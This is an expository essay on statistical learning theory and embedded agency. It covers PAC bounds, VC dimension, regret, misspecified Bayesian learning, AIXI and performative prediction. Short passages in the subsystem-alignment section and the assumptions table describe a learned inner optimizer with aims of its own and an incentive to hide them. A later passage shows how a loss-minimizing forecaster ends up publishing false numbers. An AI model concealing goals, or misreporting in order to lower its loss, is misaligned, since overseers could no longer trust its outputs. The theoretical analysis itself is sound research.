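# Statistical learning theory and the problem of embedded agency

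## What a learning guarantee says, and what makes an agent embedded

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central question is how many examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them will probably also work on examples it has not yet seen. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundations from the 1960s on, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant gave the subject the form computer scientists now know. Embedded agency is a younger and much less settled topic that concerns agents that are physical parts of the world they act on. It belongs to agent foundations, research that tries to define precisely what it means for a system to reason, choose and pursue goals. The main survey is Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

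Both fields study what a learner with limited information can achieve. A learning guarantee assumes that the learner is separate from the source of its data, but an embedded agent is part of the environment its data comes from.

### Data, hypotheses and error

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, builds up the theory from the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by color and softness. The newcomer buys some papayas, records the color and softness of each, tastes it, and labels it 1 if it is tasty or 0 if it is not. Each papaya becomes a pair (x, y), where x holds the two features and y is the label. The pairs are drawn from a probability distribution D, about which the newcomer knows nothing. D determines how often each kind of papaya turns up at the market and how likely that kind is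 to be tasty, so two papayas with the same color and softness may taste different.

A hypothesis h is a rule that gives a prediction, 0 or 1, for every x. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a hypothesis class H, the set of rules it will choose from. For papayas, H might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the color is in this range and the softness is in that range". A loss function scores each prediction against the label. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a numerical target, such as a baby's birth weight, a common loss is the squared difference. The true error of h is its expected loss on a fresh pair from D, and its training error is its average loss on the sample. The learner can calculate the training error but not the true error, and most of the theory is about the gap between them.

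An obvious strategy, called empirical risk minimization, is to pick the hypothesis with the lowest training error. With no restriction on H, this can fail completely. For example, a rule that memorizes the sample could give the recorded label for any papaya identical to one in the sample and answer 0 for all others. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its true error is one half, no better than a coin flip. Cleverer strategies also need some restriction, because by what Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the no-free-lunch theorem, every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution on which another algorithm does well. Here the restriction is the choice of H, which must be made in advance.

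The sample is linked to future data by the assumption that all pairs are drawn independently from the same D (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). D can be any distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) contrasts this with ordinary statistics, which usually assumes that D belongs to a known family and estimates its parameters. Learning theory still makes a substantial assumption. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that there is always a true distribution, however little anyone knows of it, and that it governs both which instances the learner meets and how the labels depend on them.

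The assumption that examples are identically distributed can be relaxed a little. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's exercises, each example is drawn independently from a different distribution, and a single function in H labels them all. The usual bound then holds for the error on the average of those distributions. But the distributions are fixed before learning starts, and the learner's predictions cannot change them.

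### Probably approximately correct

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", formalizes this. A class H is PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that the following holds for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, any distribution over the inputs, and any labeling that some member of H matches without error. Given at least m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε. "Approximately" refers to the error ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unrepresentative sample, such as a shopping trip on which every papaya happens to be bad.

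This version assumes realizability: some member of H makes no mistakes at all. Agnostic PAC learning, which David Haussler formalized in 1992, drops the assumption. D may be any distribution over pairs, and the learner has only to come within ε of the best that H contains:

true error of h ≤ (lowest true error in H) + ε.

The guarantee is now relative to the best rule in H. If that rule is wrong 30% of the time and ε is 0.05, a learner that is wrong 35% of the time still meets the guarantee.

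A finite class shows where the sample sizes come from. Let H contain 1,000 hypotheses, let ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and suppose first that one of the 1,000 is perfect. The learner picks any hypothesis that fits the whole sample. It can fail only if some bad hypothesis, one with a true error above 5%, happens to fit the sample as well. A bad hypothesis gets a single example right with probability at most 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that even one of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

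m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε = ln(100,000)/0.05 ≈ 230.3,

so 231 examples are enough.

Without a perfect hypothesis the learner can no longer throw out everything that makes a mistake. It needs all 1,000 training errors to lie close to the true errors at the same time. Suppose each is off by no more than ε/2. Then the hypothesis that wins on the sample looks at most ε/2 better than it is, the truly best one looks at most ε/2 worse than it is, and the winner's true error lies within ε of the best. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, puts the chance that any one training error is off by more than ε/2 at no more than 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this up over the whole class gives

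m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² = 2 ln(200,000)/0.0025 ≈ 9,764.9,

or 9,765 examples, some 42 times as many as before.

Most of the increase comes from dividing by ε² instead of ε. The size of H matters little because only its logarithm enters the formulas. Increasing H from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises the two figures to 369 and 15,292. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that the predictors a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement form a finite class. By the realizable formula, about 14 billion examples would be enough for that class at the same ε and δ. The formula doesn't account for the computation needed to search through the programs.

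### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite, and |H| is no help for them. The relevant measure is how flexibly H can label a finite set of points. H *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some hypothesis in H produces that assignment. The *VC dimension* of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large sets.

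Threshold rules on the real line answer 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. They can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals have VC dimension 2. The rectangles of the papaya example have VC dimension 4. Their dimension is no higher because, among any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also contain the remaining one. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but a class of rules built from the sine function has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

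The fundamental theorem of statistical learning is that a class H of yes/no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the same condition decides agnostic learnability. To see why finite VC dimension is necessary, suppose H shatters a set of 2m points. The labels of any m of them then carry no information about the other m, because H contains a hypothesis for every way of labeling the rest. So for any learner that sees m examples, there is a distribution on which its true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though H contains a perfect rule. If the VC dimension is infinite, this happens for every m. The proof that finite VC dimension is sufficient uses a counting lemma. Once m is larger than d + 1, a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways. When m is large, this is far fewer than the 2^m possible labelings, so the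 proof can treat the class much like a finite one.

The VC dimension d also determines how many examples a learner needs. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the best possible sample size, up to constant factors, is (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. Steve Hanneke settled the realizable case only in 2016.

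*PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (Pestov, 2011) adds two qualifications. The first is that the usual proof needs a measurability condition, which arguably every class of practical interest meets. The second, which matters more for what follows, is that the paper treats learnability as a question about information alone, so a learning rule counts even if nobody could ever construct it. Valiant's original definition was stricter and required the algorithm to run in polynomial time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat the statistical question first and computation separately, so a class that is learnable in their sense may still be infeasible for any real machine to learn.

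### Learning in sequence, learning by acting

Online learning does not assume that the data come from a distribution. In each round the learner receives an input, makes a prediction and then sees the true label. Any process may choose the sequence, including a hostile opponent. In general, no learner can guarantee few mistakes under these conditions, so the theory measures *regret*, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes over T rounds minus the number made by the best single hypothesis in H on the same sequence. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

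Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that this can be impossible even with two hypotheses. Let H contain "always 0" and "always 1", and let the opponent wait for each prediction and then announce the opposite label. Over T rounds the learner makes T mistakes, while one of the two constant rules makes at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. The standard fix is to let the learner randomize and to make the opponent commit to each label before seeing that round's coin flips. The weighted-majority algorithm keeps a weight for every hypothesis, shrinks the weight whenever the hypothesis errs, and follows a hypothesis picked at random in proportion to the weights. Its expected regret is at most √(2T ln|H|). With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 372 extra mistakes, under 4% of rounds. This guarantee requires coin flips that the environment cannot see in time, and an agent that others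 can copy or simulate may not have such coin flips.

Learning is harder without the assumption that examples come from a fixed distribution. For threshold rules, 106 i.i.d. examples are enough at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if one of the rules is perfect. In the online setting, the worst-case number of mistakes against a perfect rule equals the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for thresholds on the unit interval, as Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*. An opponent can present the midpoint of the interval where the cutoff may still lie, declare the prediction wrong, and repeat this on the half that remains. The opponent can force mistakes indefinitely this way while keeping every label consistent with some threshold.

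Reinforcement learning theory adds actions. The learner observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the learner has observed, and regret now compares the learner with the best policy. In the episodic version, the learner plays K episodes, each from the same starting state. Its regret is the sum over the episodes of V* − Vₖ, where V* is the expected reward of the best policy in one episode and Vₖ is that of the policy the learner used in episode k. The learner influences its own data, which brings it closer to an agent in the ordinary sense. But the rules that determine rewards and new states stay the same, and the state resets after each episode, so the learner's actions have no lasting effect on its environment.

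In this report, "classical" learning theory covers only PAC and agnostic PAC learning from i.i.d. examples. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) similarly uses "classical learning problem" for the i.i.d. problem. Online learning and reinforcement learning theory are extensions of the classical theory.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain embeddedness with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him "dualistic". The line between player and game, which only inputs and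 outputs cross, is a Cartesian boundary.

The precise theory of agents like Alexei begins with Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It is Bayesian prediction with a prior over all computable data sources. Each source corresponds to a program for a universal computer, and a program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ). As data come in, programs that contradict them are eliminated. The remaining programs' predictions of the next symbol are combined in proportion to their weights.

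Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards. At every step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI keeps all the programs that, given its actions so far, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received, again with weight 2^(−ℓ). It then plans backward from the last step in its planning horizon and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose as well as possible at every later step. Because later rewards count, it may explore to gain information. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain an AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world.

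Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect. She has no controller, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. She will take only one of her possible actions, so it is unclear what it means for another to have been better. She is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so unlike Alexei, she cannot start from a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. She can change the way she thinks, for better or worse. She is also made of parts, built from the same material as everything around her, and those parts may work toward different goals. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as four separate complications. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, in which case it is not obvious where her outputs are.

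One reader of the web version of *Embedded Agency* objected to the claim that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, arguing that many fractals contain perfect miniatures of themselves. Another replied that this works only for infinite sets, and that a real computer has finite memory. The reply seems to answer the objection for physical agents.

Strictly speaking, the papaya buyer is an Emmy, because she is a person at the market and the growers can see what she buys. Treating her as an Alexei is harmless as long as one shopper barely affects the harvest, and much successful statistics relies on approximations like this. Demski and Garrabrant are interested in agents for which the approximation fails, and they sort the difficulties into four areas.

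Decision theory is about choosing when outcomes are not simply a function of the action. An ordinary optimizer looks up what each available action would lead to and takes the best. Emmy may know enough about herself to prove that she will do A, which makes it unclear how she should reason about what would happen if she did B. Her world may also contain copies of her, or reliable predictions of what she will do.

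Embedded world-models are models small enough to fit inside an agent that is much smaller than its world. The agent's hypotheses therefore do not include the true world, and many theoretical guarantees no longer hold. The topic also includes uncertainty about logical facts that the agent has not worked out, and "ontological crises", in which an agent discovers that its goal refers to things that are not part of how the world really works.

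Robust delegation is the problem of an agent that builds, or turns into, a more intelligent successor. The first agent decides what to build but has to trust reasoning more powerful than its own. The successor has to work out and respect the goals of a less intelligent, inconsistent agent, and ideally it would let that agent correct it.

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a process that optimizes only for making money, and that process may propose plans that make money but wreck the world. Such conflicts can also arise by accident. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that is itself an optimizer, with aims slightly different from those of the search and an incentive to hide the difference.

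Not every problem on this list depends on embeddedness. Another reader of the web version remarked that a Cartesian agent could just as well have an ontological crisis. That seems right, since Alexei too could want something that turns out not to exist in the game he is playing.

### Where the two pictures part

The 231-example bound is a theorem, but it does not apply to Emmy because she does not meet its conditions. Learning theorists have already loosened some of these conditions for their own reasons. Agnostic learning does not require a perfect hypothesis, online learning does not require a fixed distribution, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, allows hypotheses that describe the world only in part. Some of the conditions can also fail for an outside player, who may lose a game irreversibly on the first move. The table lists each assumption, its role in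 the guarantee, and how embeddedness affects it.

| Assumption | What it contributes to the guarantee | What embeddedness does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is in the class | The learner can discard any hypothesis that makes a mistake. Agnostic learning replaces this with a comparison to the best member of the class. | The agent is smaller than its world, so no hypothesis it can store describes the world in full. |
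| The learner does not affect the data | The sample resembles the examples still to come. | Predictions and actions are events in the world. They can change later outcomes, and other agents can react to them or anticipate them. |
| Computation is free | The learner can search the whole class and work out what each hypothesis implies. | Thinking takes time and memory, and the agent stays unsure of things that already follow from what it knows. |
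| Mistakes are recoverable | Errors during PAC training cost nothing, and in a regret bound many later rounds dilute them. | One action can destroy the agent or lead into a trap, a state of permanently low reward with no way out. |
| The learner stays fixed | The algorithm in the proof is the one that runs from the first example to the last. | The agent can rewrite itself or build a successor, and its surroundings can alter it. |
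| Loss is the only criterion | Two hypotheses with the same true error count as equally good. | A hypothesis with low error may itself be an optimizer with aims of its own, and the error does not reveal them. |

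## When the true world is not among the learner's hypotheses

The 231-example guarantee depended on one of the 1,000 rules being perfect. Emmy cannot count on having a perfect hypothesis, because she lives inside the world she is modeling. An exact model of that world would have to include Emmy, and therefore the model in her head. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed self-model would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

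Running time causes a similar problem. Suppose Emmy has 1,000 hypotheses and at every step runs all of them to compare their predictions with what she sees. If each uses its full limit of a million operations per step, Emmy performs at least a billion. A hypothesis that reproduced Emmy operation by operation would also need at least a billion, a thousand times the limit. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the number of operations Emmy performs grows by the same factor. A hypothesis can still describe her roughly, or predict some of her behavior by a shortcut, but it can't reproduce her in full. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy describes such an agent as "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

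Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that an agent that acts must be able to run each of its hypotheses and also find a nearly optimal policy for it with a reasonable amount of computation. The second requirement is usually much stricter. Some partially observable environments are easy to simulate, but finding a good policy for them is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The hypotheses that meet both requirements are simple, and the real world is unlikely to be among them.

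Unlimited computation would not fully solve the problem, since even AIXI's hypotheses exclude any world that contains another AIXI. Other agents are a separate source of unrealizability, because each agent would have to model the other modeling it.

### A bound that needs no true hypothesis

Bayesian prediction keeps one useful guarantee even so. Let w(h) be the prior weight of hypothesis h, and let h(x₁…x_T) be the probability that h gives to the whole sequence of observations. The learner predicts with the weighted mixture

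M(x₁…x_T) = Σ w(h) · h(x₁…x_T), summed over all h.

The log loss of a predictor in one round is −ln of the probability it gave to what then happened. Added up over all rounds, this equals −ln of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. No term in the sum is negative, so M(x₁…x_T) is at least w(h) · h(x₁…x_T) for every h. Taking −ln of both sides gives

total loss of M ≤ total loss of h + ln(1/w(h)).

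With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the total extra loss is at most ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, however long the sequence is, whereas the weighted-majority bound on mistakes grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Under the Solomonoff prior, a 100-bit program has weight 2^(−100), so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69 more than that program's.

The derivation uses no fact about where the sequence came from, so it works just as well if every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of the posterior as the learner's trust in each. On this reading, Solomonoff induction guarantees bounded loss compared with any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable.

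### Good predictions relative to bad hypotheses

The bound doesn't establish how good the best hypothesis is or guarantee that the learner's beliefs will settle. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability the posterior can oscillate forever. A coin-toss example shows how.

Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Both start with weight one half. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. For a fair coin, this lead is a symmetric random walk. With probability 1, it returns to zero infinitely often and also wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the learner becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

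After 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads, the odds in favor of the 70% hypothesis are (7/3)^100, or about 6 × 10^36 to 1. That hypothesis has a total log loss of about 7,761, and the mixture is within ln 2 ≈ 0.7 of it, as the bound requires. A learner that had considered a fair coin would have lost only 6,931.

The learner's bad beliefs lead to bad decisions. Suppose that before each toss it can buy a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands on the side it names. The learner buys whenever it gives one side a probability above 60%, which happens whenever either side leads by at least two, so it buys on almost every toss. Each ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so over 10,000 tosses the learner can expect to lose nearly $1,000 by playing. Its probabilities are also badly calibrated, since the events it considers 70% likely happen half the time. Demski and Garrabrant add that estimates of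 averages, hidden variables and causal structure can go wrong in the same way.

The coin is a special case because the two hypotheses are exactly tied. If the second hypothesis were 35% instead of 30%, it would be closer to the truth and the posterior would settle on it, leaving the learner consistently rather than erratically wrong. The posterior can also keep switching forever without a tie, if the source alternates between longer and longer stretches of mostly heads and mostly tails.

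When the truth has positive prior weight, the merging-of-opinions theorem ensures that the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Kosoy notes on AXRP that some guarantees survive a misspecified prior if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means it settles into a stable statistical pattern. She considers this assumption too strong for realistic cases. In physics, the corresponding state is thermodynamic equilibrium, and most of what interests an agent happens before the world reaches it.

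### Why acting is harder than predicting

Agnostic guarantees work for classification because one sample can test every hypothesis. The papayas in the basket don't depend on which rule the buyer is considering, so the same 9,765 examples give usable error estimates for all 1,000 rules. In online prediction, the learner can also check every hypothesis's prediction for a round once it knows the true label.

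A learner that acts sees only what follows from the action it took. Suppose a robot can deliver parcels by the left corridor, which earns 0.6 per trip, or by the right one, which earns 0.9. Its model correctly predicts 0.6 for the left corridor but predicts only 0.1 for the right. If the robot follows its model, it will always go left. Every prediction it tests will be accurate, and it will earn 0.3 less per trip than it could, indefinitely.

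If the model instead overestimates a worthless corridor, giving it a value of 0.95, the robot will choose that corridor because of the mistake. Trying it will reveal the error, and if the true hypothesis were in its class, the robot could eventually get everything right. In a misspecified class, however, the model that best fits the new data may be wrong about another part of the environment. The robot then changes its route, meets different states and needs yet another model. There is no fixed distribution D for comparing models, because the choice of model affects the distribution.

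Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, puts numbers on the gap between prediction and planning. The agent in this paper plans with a learned approximation to an ideal Bayesian mixture. It learns from data that some "behavior policy" collected, and η is its expected extra log loss per episode, in bits, compared with the ideal mixture. Low loss on these data puts no constraint on predictions about situations that the behavior policy never reaches. For a new policy whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, the learned model's estimate of the policy's value differs from the ideal mixture's by at most

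δ + √(ln 2 · c · η / 2).

Here δ is the probability that the new policy enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the behavior policy did. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, the estimate is off by at most 0.08. If the planner's policy almost always enters situations that the behavior policy rarely or never reached, δ is close to 1 and the bound is useless, however small η is. Suwandi proves that neither term in the bound can be dropped.

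Approximation also weakens the mixture bound. For the ideal mixture, the bound is about K bits when the environment's shortest description is K bits long. Suwandi shows that for infinitely many computable environments, the extra prediction error of an approximation can be of order κ · η · 2^K, where κ measures how much more often the new policy visits some situation than the behavior policy did. For K = 20, the factor 2^K is about a million. This extra error matters for embedded agents because they can only approximate the mixture. It arises even when the true environment is in the ideal mixture, as Suwandi assumes throughout.

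### What an agnostic guarantee for action looks like

There is a natural form for an agnostic guarantee in reinforcement learning, which Kosoy sets out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*:

regret over T rounds ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + (a constant) × T × (distance from the true environment to the class).

If we divide the bound by T, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, just as it does when the truth is in the class. The second term is the loss per round that remains, however large T gets, because the learner has the wrong hypotheses.

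*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound of this kind. Its learner models the values of actions instead of the whole environment. The value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. The learner represents each value as a weighted sum of d numerical features of the state and action.

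A planner computes values backward from the end of the episode. The Bellman operator takes the estimated values for the next step and returns, for each current action, the immediate reward plus the expected value of the best next action. Even if the estimates for the next step are weighted sums of the features, the result may not be. The *inherent Bellman error*, I, is the largest possible gap between such a result and the closest weighted sum. When I is zero, applying the operator to a weighted sum always gives another weighted sum, although such sums may be far too simple to describe the environment in full.

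Over K episodes of H steps each, with d features at every step, the regret is at most about

H·d·√K + H·√d·I·K,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Take H = 10, d = 25 and I = 0.001. The first term is then 250√K and the second 0.05K. After a million episodes they contribute 0.25 and 0.05 per episode. After 100 million episodes the first contribution has fallen to 0.025, but the second is still 0.05. More experience will not reduce it. Zanette and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a cleverer algorithm could not improve on these rates in general.

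The result is stronger than it may look, because errors can grow by a constant factor at each backward step, and so exponentially over a long episode. ELEANOR, the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, avoids this growth by choosing optimistic weights for all the steps of an episode together while keeping every value estimate a weighted sum of the features. They leave open whether a computer can do this efficiently. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) gives a bound for environments in which each action has a single possible next state. The bound again contains terms that grow linearly with time, which the paper suggests is unavoidable.

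How much this helps an embedded agent is less clear. ELEANOR uses I to set how much error to allow for in its estimates, so it must be given a measure of how wrong its class is in advance. Emmy would have to know how far the world departs from her models without having a model of the world. The linear term is also useful only if it is small. Zanette and colleagues cite a result by Du and colleagues that when linear models misrepresent the values of policies by more than roughly 1/√d, or 0.2 for d = 25 features, the number of samples required can grow exponentially with d in the worst case.

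Whether a hypothesis is close to the truth depends partly on how one measures distance. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance of an observation that the hypothesis rules out. The hypothesis looks nearly right at any single step, but over 500 steps the chance of at least one such observation is more than 99%. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is then above 0.99, and its maximum is 1. A good agnostic theory needs to measure distance without counting errors that don't affect the agent's decisions. The inherent Bellman error does this to some extent, but only for value functions of a particular form and for a learner that starts afresh every episode.

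Kosoy thinks nonrealizable reinforcement learning is much less well understood than nonrealizable classification and online prediction. As far as she can tell, a Bayes-optimal agent need not satisfy an agnostic regret bound, so choosing a sensible prior and maximizing expected reward is not enough to guarantee one.

### AIXI as a part of its own history

AIXI's predictions have bounded loss compared with any computable predictor, but the known optimality results for its actions assume realizability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average over computable environments, weighted by the prior, but not in each one. This result is close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. Another result is that a modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts on it, becomes optimal in the long run in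 any environment that a randomized computer program could generate. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI performs well when the environment lies outside the class it considers.

AIXI's hypotheses also take its actions as inputs, so none of them describes where the actions come from. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. Because AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

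An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers generally assumed that this would fail, but no one had proved it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyzes the idea under the name "joint AIXI". Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts (observations and rewards), so the actions count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. This is a minimal kind of embedding, because the agent still has unlimited computing power and nothing in the model can damage or rewrite it.

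Joint AIXI is too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses, so its history may not be realizable. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee for the action sequence, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simple test environment, each action is a 0 or a 1, and the percept that follows is a copy of it. They prove that for some action sequences, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the copying rule. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct copies goes to zero, so its total log loss on percepts is infinite. Ordinary AIXI gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight, so by the mixture bound its total loss there is finite for every action sequence.

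This doesn't contradict the mixture bound, which still holds but limits only joint AIXI's total error in predicting actions and percepts. A hypothesis that predicts the actions well can gain weight even while it makes mistakes about the percepts, which the agent needs to predict in order to plan.

The paper also contains a positive result. The universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If one rescales them to sum to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions, provided the percepts never stop. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane and gives no rate of learning. Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result for random environments is unlikely, but the question remains open.

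Wyeth and Hutter show that a guarantee ordinary AIXI has for every action sequence disappears when the agent treats its actions as data. This does not prove that embedded AIXI fails, because an adversary supplies the bad action sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds another reason to doubt embedded AIXI. When joint AIXI interacts with an environment from the usual class, the resulting history may not belong to the class of distributions the agent considers.

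In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth restores realizability by giving the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, which lets programs reason about other programs that also have access to it. The ordinary convergence results for predictions then apply. Wyeth has since marked his theorem about the quality of the agent's actions as broken. He also no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address the limits on computation that real agents face.

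A model trained on complete transcripts of an agent's interactions learns to predict the agent's actions and the environment's responses together. Suwandi concludes from the result on joint AIXI that such a model's overall accuracy doesn't show that it can predict how the environment would respond to an action the agent chooses.

For prediction, then, an embedded agent can do nearly as well as its best hypothesis without realizability, and proving this requires no major addition to the agnostic theory. For action, the existing bounds cover special classes of environments and assume that the agent can start over and knows roughly how wrong its models are. Infra-Bayesianism instead uses credal sets as hypotheses. These are closed convex sets of probability distributions, which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

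## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

The papaya buyer's sample stops being useful if she posts her rule at the market. Once the sellers know that she pays for soft papayas, they can soften hard ones in the sun, and softness stops being a sign of taste. The papayas she sees afterwards come from a different distribution than her sample did, because of her rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

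In the simplest case, the prediction is a single number. Suppose that every Monday a website publishes a probability p that the town's only gas station will run dry that week. Drivers who see a high forecast fill up early, so the station runs dry with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The site begins with p = 0, and shortages occur in 30% of weeks. Once it has measured this rate, it publishes 0.3, and shortages then occur in 45% of weeks. Waiting for more data would not have helped, because data gathered under a forecast of 0 show only how often shortages occur under that forecast. Further retraining gives 0.45, then 0.525, and the forecasts approach 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 is self-consistent, meaning that publishing it produces shortages at the predicted rate, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and retraining no longer changes it.

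### Accurate forecasts and low losses

For a forecast p of an event with probability q, the expected squared error, or Brier loss, is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second how far off the forecast is. When the data source is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the second term, so the correct probability gives the lowest loss. The website's forecast affects both terms. With q = 0.3 + 0.5p, the sum simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. The station then runs dry with probability 0.8, so the forecast is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the loss. But an event with probability 0.8 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.6, so the first term falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The total loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the self-consistent forecast.

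A website that minimizes its loss will therefore publish a false number and cause more shortages, even if causing shortages is not part of its objective.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution D with a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data when the learner deploys a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if, once it is deployed, no other model has a lower expected loss on the resulting data. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data that results from its own deployment. In the gas station example, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal one is 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

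Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three constants. The map is ε-sensitive if changing θ by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability one must move, times how far, to turn one into the other.) The loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data. It is γ-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

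ε < γ/β.

For the gas station, ε is 0.5, because a change in the forecast changes the probability of a shortage by half as much. For the Brier loss, β and γ are both 2. The condition is therefore 0.5 < 1, which holds. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ = 0.5, and in the example the distance halves each round, from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. The theorem guarantees a forecast within 0.01 of the stable point after nine rounds, though six are enough here.

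The condition can't be weakened in general. If the station ran dry with probability 1 − p, then ε would be 1, and retraining from 0 would alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although 0.5 is stable. Perdomo and colleagues also show that strong convexity is needed, by constructing a smooth, convex loss for which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however small ε is.

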